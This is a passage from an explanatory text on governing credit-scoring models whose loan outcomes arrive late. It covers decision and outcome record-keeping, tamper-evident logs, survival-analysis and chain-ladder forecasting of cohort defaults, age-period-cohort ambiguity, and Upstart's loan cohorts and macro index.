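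Another reason not to retrain hastily is that a lender can mistake noise for change. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, argue that the drift a detector reports may come from how its user divided the data into time windows. In their comparisons, ordinary batch learning often did better than methods that react to detected drift. Plasse and Adams (2017), in *Improving Credit Scoring Performance Using Delay-Aware Streaming Analytics*, had more success with a model that updates continuously and gives a loan less weight the longer its outcome took to arrive. On more than 36,000 British personal loans from 1994 and 1995, with simulated delays, the model reached an AUC of 0.785, against 0.768 for a standard logistic regression. But the gain depended on how quickly the model discounted old data, and at some fixed settings its AUC was only about 70% of the standard model's.

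Slow retraining also has a drawback, because it keeps an outdated model in use. If the lender trains only on complete outcomes and releases a version every January, the January 2027 version is trained without any student loans but is used to decide student applications until January 2028. With monthly releases, student loans enter the training data in July 2027. An overseer who slows releases to limit the number of unjudged versions therefore leaves the newest borrowers to a model with no data on them for six more months.

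A lender can separate training from release by training a candidate every month and releasing it only if it beats the current model. Amed and colleagues did this and used seven different models for the Lending Club loans over the twelve months. They kept one model for the small-business loans in use for a full year. A lender can also cap the number of versions it releases before the first one matures. Comparing models still requires loans with known outcomes, however. In January 2027, the newest of those loans date from before the student website, so scoring students well doesn't improve a candidate's test result, and the candidate may lose to one that scores them badly.

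## Records that tie each decision to its later outcome

To compare a candidate model with the current one, the lender has to know which outcome belongs to which decision. The scoring software records the decisions, and a loan ledger that another company may run records the payments a year or more later. Over a year, the lender replaces its model twelve times, and borrowers refinance, move house or change their names. If the lender didn't plan in advance how to link the two sets of records, it can rarely match them afterwards.

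*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) argues that the owner of an automated system should keep technical and organisational records at each step, so that others can assess single decisions as well as the whole process. The exact fields, it says, depend on the system and its purpose. Related work on *decision provenance* traces data through connected systems, which helps a reviewer find where a wrong input came from. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) lists specific fields. Solozobov surveyed more than 25 existing formats and found none that covered all of the following: the model's output, the business rules, the other systems involved and any human intervention.

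Solozobov's format, the Decision Event Schema, describes one decision at a time. A lender whose outcomes arrive late also has to fix in advance what it expects, and then to add what happens for years afterwards. It needs three linked records:

| Record | When the lender writes it | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Launch record | Once per model version, before release | Intended result, optimised target, outcome definition, expected curve, alarm limits |
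| Decision record | Once per application, at the moment of decision | Identifier, inputs as they stood, model and rule versions, score, cut-off, probability of the action, human override, terms offered |
| Outcome log | One entry per event, for as long as the loan lasts | Loan and decision identifiers, event, date of the event, date of recording, source |

For the applicant who received $10,000 on 10 January 2026, the first two records might look like this:

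| Record | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Intended result | Repayment over 36 months, with losses of at most $1.39 million per cohort |
| Launch | Optimised target | Default within 12 months |
| Launch | Outcome definition 1 | A payment 90 days overdue within 12 months of the start of the loan |
| Launch | Expected curve | 0.25% at month 4, 1.4% at month 6, 2.7% at month 8, 5% at month 12 |
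| Launch | Alarm limit | More than 44 defaults in a cohort at month 6, against 28 expected |
| Decision | Identifier | D-48213 |
| Decision | Inputs | Income $52,000 (payslip, December 2025); debts $6,400 and credit score 680 (credit bureau, 10 January 2026) |
| Decision | Versions | Model 2026-01, rule 7 |
| Decision | Score and cut-off | 4%; approve below 10% |
| Decision | Action | Approve, with probability 1 because chance played no part |
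| Decision | Human override | None |
| Decision | Terms | 36 months at 12% a year, $332 a month |

### Fixing expectations before release

The lender writes the launch record before the model makes its first decision. If it waited until July, when the January cohort showed 45 defaults at six months, a manager could sincerely argue that January borrowers always struggle after Christmas and that 45 was the sensible forecast all along. American courts guard against this when they review government agencies. Brandes (2026) recounts in *Record Sufficiency* that the courts judge an agency's action on the grounds it gave at the time and distrust reasons it supplies later. Brandes adds that a record written afterwards may be accurate, but a reader can't tell it apart from a rationalisation.

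A lender with a good reason to change the forecast curve can issue a second version with its own date and keep the first. Reviewers can then see when the forecast changed and how many defaults the lender knew about on that day.

The lender has to keep the intended result on file the longest, because it can't compare the cohort's total losses with the $1.39 million limit until January 2029. By then the employees who chose that limit may have left.

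### What the decision record has to preserve

Many logs hold enough information to replay a decision by running the same inputs through the same model and getting the same output. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that evaluating the decision also requires a reviewer to judge whether the right data were available and whether the model suited the case. For a replay, it is enough to know that an applicant's income was entered as $52,000, but the reviewer also needs to know if the applicant typed that figure into a form herself and nobody checked it. The record of each decision therefore includes the source and date of every input.

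When a person overrides a model, the record needs both what the model proposed and what the person decided. Solozobov's schema also requires the time of the override, who made it and why. In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016), Agarwal, Bird and colleagues describe how their software chose which article to show first on the news site MSN, and how editors sometimes locked a different one in place. They found that typical systems recorded only the editors' choice. If a branch manager approves an applicant whom the model refused and the applicant later defaults, a record that shows only "approved" makes the default look like the model's mistake.

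If the lender approves some applicants by lottery, it also has to log each applicant's chance of approval, because later estimates for refused applicants depend on that number. The record should also include the loan's terms, because a higher interest rate can itself raise the risk of default.

### Storing inputs instead of recomputing them

If the lender saves space by storing only a customer number and looks up the rest later, the data will have changed since the decision. In early 2025, many American student-loan borrowers appeared on credit reports as newly overdue. Those who had scores between 620 and 719 lost 140 points on average, according to *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025), a post on Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. If a borrower has a score of 680 when she gets her loan and then loses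 140 points, a lookup a year later returns 540.

A model trained on scores looked up later would learn that people with a score of 540 tend to default. That pattern wouldn't have helped predict her default, because her score was 680 when she applied. The default itself lowered the score that was supposed to predict it. The model therefore looks excellent on old data but does much worse on new applicants, whose scores have not yet fallen.

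Agarwal and colleagues measured how far such errors distort an evaluation. They took a day of MSN data, assigned a random 80% of it to training and the rest to testing, and damaged the training part in ways they had met in practice. They then estimated how well the resulting policy performed, once on the training data and once on the test data. With correct data, the two estimates were always within 5% of each other. With damaged data they diverged:

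| Damage to the training data | Factor between the two estimates |
|---|---|
| Browsing history replaced with default values in 20% of cases | 1.2 |
| Clicks on two popular articles arrive ahead of all others | 1.3 |
| Demographic inputs missing | 2.4 |
| Actions overridden in 10% of cases, with the old probabilities kept | 3.0 |
| The chosen action included among the inputs | 8.7 |

These numbers come from clicks on news, where the wait for an outcome was ten minutes, so they can't be applied directly to loans, although the mechanisms behind them can. A lender could easily make the equivalent of the worst error in the table, because a field such as "repayment account number" is empty for everyone the lender refused and can go unnoticed among several hundred inputs.

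Recomputing an input exactly is also difficult. One customer of the same software, the advertising company TrackRevenue, used click statistics that gave older clicks less weight. Agarwal and colleagues needed several weeks to reproduce those statistics consistently, partly because the company had changed how it collected them. A lender that tried to reconstruct "average bank balance" for 2026 from its 2029 systems would have to account for three years of such changes.

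### Two dates for every event

The outcome log grows by one line each time something happens. For the January loan it might run as follows:

| Date of event | Date of recording | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Jan 2026 | 10 Jan 2026 | Start of loan L-20977 under decision D-48213 | Ledger |
| 10 Feb to 10 Jun 2026 | Same days | Payment of instalments 1 to 5 | Ledger |
| 10 Jul 2026 | 10 Jul 2026 | Payment of instalment 6 | Ledger |
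| 10 Jul 2026 | 14 Jul 2026 | Correction: payment returned, instalment 6 still due | Borrower's bank |
| 24 Jul 2026 | 24 Jul 2026 | Payment of instalment 6 | Ledger |
| 10 Aug 2026 to 10 Jan 2027 | Same days | Payment of instalments 7 to 12 | Ledger |
| 10 Jan 2027 | 11 Jan 2027 | End of window: no default under definition 1 | Lender |

Database engineers call this *bitemporal* storage, because each line has one date for when something happened and another for when the lender learned of it. The lender never overwrites a line. When the bank returned the July payment, the lender added a correction and kept the original line.

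The log therefore shows that the lender now believes the borrower missed her payment on 10 July, but that on 12 July it still believed she had paid. If the correction had replaced the original entry, a reviewer would see that the loan was overdue on 12 July and wonder why nobody had called the borrower.

The difference also affects whole cohorts. Suppose a lender learns of some defaults late. At the end of July it knows of 28 six-month defaults among the January loans, and by the end of August it knows of 31. The February loans reach six months at the end of August, with 28 known defaults. Comparing 28 with 31 suggests that the February loans are better. But each cohort had 28 known defaults on the day it reached six months, so comparing them at that point shows no improvement.

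### The join, step by step

To find out how the January cohort performed, the lender joins the three records:

1. It fixes a reporting date, say 31 January 2027, and a version of the outcome definition.
2. It selects every decision record from January 2026, refusals included, and checks that there are 5,000.
3. It uses the decision identifier to find the loan that followed from each of the 2,000 approvals.
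4. It collects the events that happened within 12 months of each loan's start and that it had recorded by the reporting date.
5. It applies the definition and gives each loan one of four labels: default, no default, not yet known, or no link found.
6. It checks that the four groups add up to 2,000 and compares the result with the launch record.

The last label in step 5 prevents the common mistake of counting a loan with no recorded outcome as repaid. Agarwal and colleagues' software waits a set time for each outcome and, if nothing arrives, can record a preset value such as zero. That works for clicks, because a reader who hasn't clicked within ten minutes almost certainly won't. On a loan, a missing outcome could mean that the borrower is paying on time or that the link has broken. Suppose the lender passes badly overdue loans to a collection agency, which gives them new account numbers,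 and 40 of the cohort's 100 defaults lose their link this way. If the lender counts missing outcomes as repayment, it reports 60 defaults, a rate of 3% instead of 5%.

The waiting time should also be the same for every loan, since defaults would otherwise enter the data months before good loans do.

When the lender uses the join for training, it needs a second cut-off date, for the inputs. The stored inputs already meet this cut-off, but they cover only what the old model used. Suppose the lender wants to know whether the number of recent loan applications elsewhere would have improved its predictions. It never stored that number, so it has to reconstruct it from credit-bureau data. On 15 January 2026 the bureau sent a late report that the borrower had applied for two other loans in December. The lender could not have known about these applications when it made its decision on 10 January.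 A *point-in-time join* excludes them by filtering on the date they were recorded. Filtering on the date they were made would include them and make the new input look more useful than it could have been.

### Where the link breaks

Refinancing hides failures especially well. Suppose a borrower is two instalments behind in June and the lender gives her a new loan of $10,500 to pay off the old one. The ledger now shows the January loan as repaid in full. If she defaults on the new loan in December, the January decision still counts as a success unless the log links the two loans. One workable rule is to count whatever happens to the new loan as an outcome of the January decision too, until the January decision's window closes. The same default then counts against two decisions, which is a fair way to score both models, but the lender must count the lost money only once. The study of the British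 lender avoided the problem by adding up everything an applicant paid on the first loan and all later ones.

The log should also record early repayment as a separate event, whether the borrower used her own money or a competitor's loan. She counts as a good borrower under the 12-month definition, but the lender never sees whether she could have kept up the payments for three years.

When a lender sells a loan, it stops seeing whether the borrower defaults. If it sells 500 ordinary loans from the January cohort to an investor at month 6, about 18 of the 72 defaults still to come will be on the investor's books. Counting the sold loans as good would lower the cohort's default rate from 5% to 4.1%. The lender can ask for outcome reports in the sale contract, or it can mark the loans as incomplete from the date of sale. It can safely ignore the sold loans only if they were chosen at random, which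 is rare in sales to investors.

Identifiers change when companies merge, when a new firm takes over the ledger, or when a borrower marries and changes the name on their credit file. A table that maps old identifiers to new ones, with the date of each change, preserves the link between each decision and its outcome. Matching on name and date of birth works for most people, but it fails more often for those who have recently changed their name or address, who may not be typical borrowers.

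Sometimes an outcome can be traced to several decisions. Suppose a second automated system handles late payers and grants three-month payment holidays to 30 borrowers in the cohort who would otherwise have defaulted within the year. The cohort then shows 70 defaults, or 3.5%, and the approval model appears to have been too cautious. Solozobov's schema has a field for earlier decisions that fed into the present one, so a reviewer can follow the chain from approval to payment holiday, and the lender can report borrowers with and without holidays separately. The records can't show how many of the 30 would have defaulted without help, and the lender would have to grant some holidays by lottery to find out.

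### When an outcome changes its meaning

Even when a record links a decision to the correct outcome, it can mislead if the outcome label changes. Lenders rely on credit bureaus for information about a borrower's other debts but don't control what the bureaus receive. This mattered when the American government stopped and then restarted the reporting of late student-loan payments.

In March 2020 the government suspended payments on federal student loans. It also had past-due loans marked as current, and later did the same for defaulted loans. Payments resumed in October 2023, but for another year loan companies did not report missed payments to credit bureaus. During that year the Education Department reset loans to current once they were more than 90 days overdue. At the end of 2024 only 1.0% of student-loan borrowers appeared on credit reports as seriously overdue or in default, according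 to Liberty Street Economics' *Student Loan Balance and Repayment Trends Since the Pandemic Disruption* (2025). All of these borrowers held private loans or older federal loans owned by commercial lenders.

A second post, Liberty Street Economics' *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), estimated what the credit reports left out by adding figures from Federal Student Aid, the government office that runs the loans, to the credit-bureau data. By the end of September 2024, 9.7 million people owed more than $250 billion in student loans that were at least 30 days overdue, or 15.6% of student-loan balances.

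Reporting then resumed, and in the first quarter of 2025 the share of balances at least 90 days overdue rose from below 1% to nearly 8%. That quarter, 13.7% of borrowers were seriously overdue or in default, slightly below the 14.4% in early 2020. Many people had already been missing payments for months, and the rise in overdue balances came mostly from the return of reporting.

The size of the jump depends on the measure. The New York Fed also calculates an annualised flow, the balances that newly reach 90 days overdue as a share of those that had not done so a quarter earlier. That flow rose from 0.70% in the last quarter of 2024 to 16.19% a year later, according to the bank's table reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Household Debt Balances Grow Modestly; Early Delinquencies Level Out for Non-Housing Debts*. By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 7.83%, according to the New York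 Fed. Over the same months the total share of overdue balances kept rising, to 10.6% in June 2026 in the New York Fed's *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026) and 10.9% at the end of September in Farrington (2026), in *New York Fed*. An outcome definition has to state which measure it uses, because the flow has halved while the total share is still growing.

Now suppose a lender had defined its outcome as falling 90 days behind on any debt in the borrower's credit report within 12 months. It makes 2,000 loans in October 2023 and another 2,000 in October 2024. In each cohort, 100 borrowers fall behind on ordinary debts and another 40 only on their federal student loans:

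| Cohort | Borrowers 90 days behind | Visible on credit reports | Rate the lender measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 140 | 100 | 5% |
| October 2024 | 140 | 140 | 7% |

The measured rate rose by two points even though the borrowers behaved identically. A model trained on the first cohort would learn that student debt is harmless, and an alarm on the second cohort would lead the lender to look for a change in its applicants.

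A lender that counts only defaults on its own loans would have kept a stable label, but its inputs would still have changed. The median credit score of borrowers who were behind on student loans in 2019 rose from 501 to 575 within a year, because the government's action had cleared their records. Some people with a score of 575 in 2020 would therefore have received a score near 500 from the same bureau a year earlier. This reporting rule caused concept drift because the same score now corresponded to a different level of risk.

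Outcomes with stricter definitions took longer to appear. A federal student loan goes into default only after 270 days without payment, so the first new defaults appeared in the last quarter of 2025. Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026) reports about 1 million that quarter and 2.6 million in the next. A court case had put payments on hold for another 7 million borrowers, some of whom may default later. Credit reports also drop defaults after seven years, so in early 2025 they showed only about 1.7 million of the 5.3 million borrowers in default.

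A lender can protect itself by logging the raw status it receives, the source and the reporting rule in force, and deriving the label in a separate step. It could then relabel federal student loans in the October 2023 cohort from "current" to "not reported". Leaving those loans out of both cohorts gives a rate of 5% in each and removes the false alarm. The lender could have seen from Federal Student Aid's figures that something was missing, but those figures are national totals, so it couldn't use them to correct an individual borrower's label.

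The New York Fed made a similar change to its own report, replacing one brand of credit score with another from the first quarter of 2026. It announced the switch with a dated note and a technical paper on the effects. A similar entry, giving the date and effects of the change, belongs in the lender's records whenever a bureau, a ledger company or the lender itself redefines a field.

### Protecting the records from alteration

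The team that tunes the model has the best access to these records and the most to gain from flattering ones. Changing a default to a late payment, or moving the expected curve up by half a point, takes a minute. A *hash chain* makes such changes visible. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and the slightest change to the data produces a completely different code. Each record includes the hash of the one before it:

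hash<sub>n</sub> = H(record<sub>n</sub>, hash<sub>n−1</sub>)

Solozobov's schema seals each decision record by storing its hash in the next record. If someone changes record 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 501. Since a loan's outcome arrives long after the decision record is sealed, the lender adds the outcome as a new record that refers to the original, without changing the original.

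Anyone who controls the whole chain can still alter record 500 and recalculate every hash after it, which takes seconds at 5,000 decisions a month. So every day the lender sends the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor. A rewritten chain would not match the auditor's copies.

A hash chain can't show whether a record was true when it was made. Solozobov notes that secure logs protect entries made before an intruder takes control of the system, but can't stop the intruder from deleting records or adding false ones afterwards. Automatic format checks are no better at detecting false records. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented decision records, with one defect in each version. A standard format check rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the rule, the scope and the route of appeal were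 present but empty. The test shows that a lender needs somebody to compare a random sample of records with payslips and bank statements, but it gives no error rate for real records because Brandes planted the defects himself.

Missing records are harder to find than altered ones. Brandes cites work by Zhao and colleagues showing that a log written only by the audited party is not enough to prove that nothing was left out. Numbering the decisions in sequence, as Solozobov's schema does, exposes later deletions but not decisions that never entered the log. The lender needs an outside count to find those. Its bank paid out $20 million in January, so the log should contain 2,000 approvals of $10,000 each. Refusals involve no payment, but if the lender buys a credit report on every applicant, the bureau's invoice should list 5,000 reports.

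Custody should therefore lie outside the team that tunes the model, for example with the risk or audit department. The tuning team can read everything and propose new outcome definitions, but only the custodian can add them. In a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, summarised by Brandes, most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation called the change positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing of records, classified events favourably or falsified entries. The survey can't show how common such interference is, but a separate custodian costs little.

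### How much to keep

Solozobov estimates, from calculation rather than measurement, that a full decision record takes 5 to 20 kilobytes and a minimal one 200 to 500 bytes. At the upper end of these ranges, full records of the lender's 5,000 applications would fill 100 megabytes a month, which costs almost nothing to store. A payment company that makes 1,000 decisions a second would need about 1.7 terabytes a day for full records or 43 gigabytes for minimal ones.

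Solozobov therefore proposes full records for high-stakes or unusual decisions and minimal ones for routine cases. This suits an investigation that starts soon after the decision, but it has a serious drawback when outcomes arrive late, because the ten fields that the schema always requires include neither the inputs nor the model's score. The most costly mistakes are often cases that looked routine, such as a fraudulent payment that the model considered safe. When the fraud report arrives 90 days later, the company has no record of the inputs to help it learn what went wrong. It could also keep full records for a random 1% of all payments, at about 17 gigabytes a day, to get an unbiased sample of its routine decisions.

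Privacy is a stronger reason for a lender to keep less data. Over three years, it would hold the income, debts and repayment history of 72,000 borrowers and of 108,000 people it refused. Solozobov's schema replaces personal inputs with their hashes by default. A hash lets an auditor confirm that a payslip produced in 2028 is the one the lender used in 2026, but nobody can retrain a model on hashes or use them to check whether borrowers with irregular incomes did worse than others. An intruder can also recover an income from its hash unless the lender has mixed a secret key into the calculation. There are only about 1,700 incomes between $30,000 and $200,000 in steps of $100, so the intruder can hash them all and look for a match.

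Encryption preserves more of the records' usefulness. The lender encrypts each person's inputs with a separate key, stores them outside the hash chain and puts only their hash in the chain. To erase someone's data, it destroys that person's key, which leaves the chain intact. The lender can keep the score, the action and the outcome without a name, so it can still calculate cohort totals. But it can no longer use the erased inputs to ask new questions about old decisions, such as whether a group that nobody had thought to examine in 2026 received worse treatment.

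Full inputs are worth keeping at least until the outcome window closes. The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, which would end before any January loan had matured. Twelve months is enough to check the optimised target, but testing that target against the intended result takes the full 36 months, plus time for analysis. The lender has a good case for keeping approved borrowers' inputs that long, but a weaker one for refused applicants, who never became customers and whose records will never gain an outcome. After a year, the lender could replace refused applicants' exact figures with broad bands, which would still show what kinds of applicants it had been turning away.

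## Reading cohorts before they are complete

Because the launch record contains an expected default curve, the lender can start checking its January loans as soon as the first defaults appear. It expects 28 of the 2,000 borrowers (1.4%) to have defaulted by month 6. Suppose 38 (1.9%) have. That is below the alarm limit of 44, but the lender has to price next month's loans now, so it needs to estimate how many of the January borrowers will have defaulted by month 12.

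Lenders usually plot each cohort's cumulative default rate against the age of its loans. On a chart of these *cohort curves*, the six-month default rates for December and January loans appear next to each other, although they are a month apart on the calendar.

### Hazards and unfinished loans

At the end of January 2027, the lender has followed its September loans for four months. If a September borrower is still paying, statisticians call her loan *censored*, because the lender doesn't yet know whether she will keep paying for the next eight months. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that developed in large part from studies of how long patients live, includes such a loan for the months in which the lender observed it and excludes it after that.

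The basic quantity is the monthly *hazard*, the risk that a loan still open at the start of a month defaults during it. If n<sub>t</sub> loans began their t-th month under observation and d<sub>t</sub> of them defaulted in that month, then:

h<sub>t</sub> = d<sub>t</sub> / n<sub>t</sub>

S(t) = (1 − h<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − h<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − h<sub>t</sub>)

S(t) is the *Kaplan-Meier estimate* of the share of loans that get through t months without a default, and 1 − S(t) is the cumulative default rate. For the twelve cohorts of 2026, and assuming for now that nobody pays off a loan early, every second month looks like this:

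| Month of the loan's life | Cohorts old enough | Loans at risk | Defaults | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 18,000 | 45 | 0.25% |
| 6 | 7 | 13,895 | 91 | 0.65% |
| 8 | 5 | 9,795 | 65 | 0.66% |
| 10 | 3 | 5,799 | 39 | 0.67% |
| 12 | 1 | 1,910 | 10 | 0.52% |

Multiplying the survival rates for all twelve months gives 95%, so the default rate is 5%. The same 24,000 loans and 480 defaults gave 2% when the lender counted unfinished loans as good, and 20% when it dropped them. The January cohort alone also gives 5%, but with a standard error of 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.27 for the pooled estimate.

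The pooled estimate relies on young loans behaving like older ones at the same age. The hazard for month 12 comes entirely from January's borrowers. If the mix of borrowers has changed since then, as in the student example, the lender should calculate a separate estimate for each group.

### Borrowers who pay off early

A borrower who repays the whole loan in month 7 can no longer default on it. Early repayment is therefore a *competing event*, and treating it as ordinary censoring gives a misleading default rate.

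Suppose 28 borrowers default in the first six months, 400 then pay off their loans, and 72 of the remaining 1,572 default by month 12. The lender has 100 defaults on 2,000 loans, or 5%. The Kaplan-Meier formula, with the 400 treated as censored, gives 1 − (1,972/2,000) × (1,500/1,572), or 5.9%. This is the rate the lender would have seen if the 400 had stayed and defaulted as often as everyone else, which nobody can check. To get the actual share, the lender weights each month's hazard by O<sub>t</sub>, the fraction of the original loans still open when the month begins:

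Cumulative default rate = O<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub> + O<sub>2</sub>h<sub>2</sub> + … + O<sub>t</sub>h<sub>t</sub>

Here that gives 1.4% + 3.6% = 5%.

Early repayment also affects comparisons between cohorts. If interest rates rise and only 100 borrowers in the next cohort find a cheaper loan elsewhere, 1,872 remain. At the same hazard, 86 of them default, and the cohort ends at 5.7% although the monthly risk of an open loan hasn't changed. A lender can allow for this with an *actual-to-expected ratio* that takes account of how many loans were still open:

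A/E = actual defaults / (n<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>2</sub>h<sub>2</sub> + … + n<sub>t</sub>h<sub>t</sub>)

The hazards are predicted, and each n is the number of loans actually at risk. For this cohort the ratio is 114/114, or 1. It would have been 1.14 against the original curve.

### From month 6 to month 12

If early repayments in the January cohort ran as predicted, its ratio at month 6 is 38/28, or 1.36. The simplest forecast applies that ratio to the rest of the curve, which gives 1.36 × 5% = 6.8%, or 136 defaults.

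Insurers have long made the same calculation, which they call *chain-ladder*. An insurer learns of some accidents years after they happen, so it measures how much claims from past years grew from one age to the next and multiplies the latest total by those growth factors. In the lender's expected curve, defaults grow by a factor of 1.93 from month 6 to month 8, 1.48 from month 8 to month 10, and 1.25 from month 10 to month 12. Together these factors multiply to 3.57, and 38 × 3.57 is again 136.

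In the early months, the factor is so large that small chance differences in defaults change the forecast a lot. At month 4 it is 20, so seven defaults instead of the expected five would raise the forecast from 100 to 140. Insurers often use a more cautious method, Bornhuetter-Ferguson, which keeps the original forecast for the remaining months. At month 6, the lender would add the 72 later defaults it originally expected to the 38 it has seen, for a total of 110, or 5.5%.

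The final rate may also stay at 5%. Suppose the lender used to let borrowers in difficulty postpone an instalment and stopped doing so in January. Some people who would have defaulted in the autumn now default in the summer, which raises the early count without changing the final rate.

| Total defaults by month | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 28 | 41 | 54 | 67 | 80 | 100 |
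| Higher risk throughout | 38 | 56 | 73 | 91 | 109 | 136 |
| Ten extra defaults, then normal | 38 | 51 | 64 | 77 | 90 | 110 |
| Same defaults, earlier | 38 | 49 | 60 | 72 | 83 | 100 |

All three explanations fit the figures for month 6. Over the next three months they imply 53, 39 and 34 new defaults, and chance moves such counts by about six or seven. By month 9 the lender can probably tell whether risk is higher throughout, but it will struggle to separate the other two. By then it has also lent another $60 million. It can shorten the wait by looking for a cause, since a change in its own collection rules should be in its records. (A count of 28 typically varies by about five, so part of the gap may be chance as well.)

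### Loan age, cohort and date

If risk really is higher throughout, the January model version may have approved worse borrowers, or the economy may have weakened after it approved them. Both lead to more defaults, but the lender would respond differently to each.

A loan's age, its cohort and the calendar date can all affect its monthly hazard. For a lender that releases a new model every month, the cohort also identifies the model version. But any two of age, cohort and date determine the third, since cohort + age = date. A loan made in January can only be six months old in July. Statisticians call this the *age-period-cohort problem*.

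The next table shows hazards for three cohorts, with the first cell set to 100:

| Cohort | Month 7 | Month 8 | Month 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 110 | 121 |
| February | 110 | 121 | 133 |
| March | 121 | 133 | 146 |

One explanation is that the economy gets 10% worse every month, while the models and the effect of loan age stay constant. Another is that the economy is stable, each model version is 10% worse than the last, and every loan naturally becomes 10% riskier with each month of age. Both produce exactly these numbers, as do countless mixtures of the two. In general, if

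log h = a(age) + c(cohort) + p(date),

then adding k × date to the last term and subtracting k × age and k × cohort from the others leaves every hazard unchanged, whatever k is. More data of the same kind doesn't help.

Only steady trends are ambiguous in this way. If employers lay off many people in one month, defaults jump a few months later on loans of every age, including those that last year's models approved. A faulty model version raises defaults only in its own cohort. The lender should check whether defaults on its 2025 loans were also about 36% above forecast from April to July 2026. If they were, the economy is the likelier cause, although a downturn may hit recent borrowers harder than people who have already paid for a year.

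The lender has to add an assumption to separate steady trends. It can fix the effect of loan age at the value it measured in calmer years, or estimate the effect of the date from other lenders' loans to similar borrowers. In the table, the lender would attribute the whole rise to the economy if it assumed that hazards are flat from month 7 to month 9, and to the models if it assumed that they naturally climb by 10% a month. The lender should note its assumption in the launch record because the conclusion depends on it.

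An experiment would require fewer assumptions. The lender could let last year's model decide a random tenth of applications. Loans from the two models would then have the same age and face the same economy, so any difference in default rates beyond chance would come from the models. But a tenth of a year's lending is about 2,400 loans and 120 expected defaults, which is only enough to detect a large difference.

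### Upstart's 2021 and 2022 loans

Upstart, an American company, uses machine-learning models to approve and price loans that banks and investors fund. At first its later cohorts looked better than its earlier ones. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) reported that the later cohorts had earned significantly higher returns, and described this as consistent with a better-trained model. (Carmichael worked at Upstart.) But US stimulus payments in 2020 reduced defaults on most kinds of loan, which could also have made the later cohorts look better.

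The pattern then reversed. In March 2022, S&P Global (2022) reported that David Chiaverini, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, had lowered his rating of Upstart's shares because securitisations from 2021 were deteriorating faster than those from 2018 to 2020. A securitisation is a pool of loans that backs notes sold to investors. Its loans usually date from around the same time, so investors can follow it much like a cohort.

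In *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model*, Upstart's chief executive, Girouard (2022), blamed the end of stimulus in late 2021 for a large rise in defaults on most types of loan, which he said was expected. He supported the model with figures on almost two million loans, showing that Upstart's risk grades separated good borrowers from bad far better than ordinary credit scores did. Those figures measure how well the model ranked borrowers, but investors were complaining about the level of losses. He also gave an expected return of 9.8% a year across all cohorts since 2018, against a target of about 8%. That average gives a small early cohort as much weight as a large recent one, and the 2021 loans still had years to run. For loans sold to institutional investors, he expected 12 quarterly cohorts to beat their targets and five to miss them, a total of 17, although the period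 has only 16 quarters.

Shareholders who sued Upstart alleged in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2022) that the model could not assess risk in a changing economy and had been approving less and less creditworthy loans. In the terms used above, they described a cohort effect, while Girouard described a date effect.

Rating agencies publish figures that Upstart doesn't control. Morningstar DBRS (2024) had first expected a 2022 securitisation, Upstart Securitization Trust 2022-1, to lose 14.65% of its original balance over its life. By February 2024 it had already lost 21.11%, which was 44% more than the first forecast, and 38.25% of the balance was still outstanding. The agency raised its forecast to 33.75%, 2.3 times the original, which implies losing about a third of what borrowers still owed. Three securitisations from 2021 were also above forecast,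 but they kept their ratings because their investors had enough protection against losses.

Later reports were more favourable. Using data from July 2025, the rating agency KBRA upgraded some notes from another group of Upstart securitisations. In April 2026, it reported that one of the three 2021 deals had repaid all its notes, $671 million in total (KBRA, 2026). Full repayment shows that the protection was sufficient, but a deal can repay its investors even if its loans lose more than anyone forecast.

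### An index built from the lender's own loans

In March 2023, Upstart (2023) launched the Upstart Macro Index, which estimates how much the economy is raising or lowering defaults on the company's loans. A value of 1.0 means conditions match the long-run average, and 1.25 means they make defaults 25% more frequent. Upstart reported that the index stood at 1.50 on 3 September 2026 and 1.49 on 3 December.

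Upstart adds calendar time as a variable to a model that already uses thousands of facts about borrowers and loans (Upstart, 2026). It then varies the date and attributes the resulting change in predicted risk to the economy. The model predicts how borrowers move between stages of delinquency each month, so its predictions can change before loans default.

To judge a cohort, an investor needs to compare the index with the level the lender assumed when it priced the loans. On Upstart's podcast *Leaders in Lending*, co-founder Paul Gu gives the example of loans priced for an index of 2.0 when the observed value is 1.8. Defaults then run 10% below expectation, even though 1.8 is high by historical standards.

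The index peaked at 1.68 in January 2024, according to a release that Upstart issued in July 2026. Even if it had stayed at that peak throughout, it would explain losses of 2.3 times the forecast on the 2022 securitisation only if the forecast had assumed an index of about 0.73. Stimulus may have made such a low figure look reasonable. But Morningstar DBRS made the forecast itself and may have misjudged these borrowers, so the gap doesn't prove that Upstart's model was at fault.

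Could the index itself absorb a model's errors? The hypothetical lender shows how. Suppose the economy doesn't change at all, but from July 2026 its models approve borrowers who are 20% riskier than predicted, for a reason that none of the inputs capture. The lender builds a simple index by dividing each month's actual first-year defaults by the predicted number:

| Month | Share of predicted defaults from the newer loans | Index |
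|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 0% | 1.00 |
| January 2027 | 28% | 1.06 |
| April 2027 | 67% | 1.13 |
| July 2027 | 100% | 1.20 |

The result looks like an economy in slow decline. Splitting the ratio by cohort would reveal the fault, because it stays at 1.0 for older loans but is 1.2 for newer ones. If the models had got worse gradually, the split would be much harder to interpret, for the reason given above.

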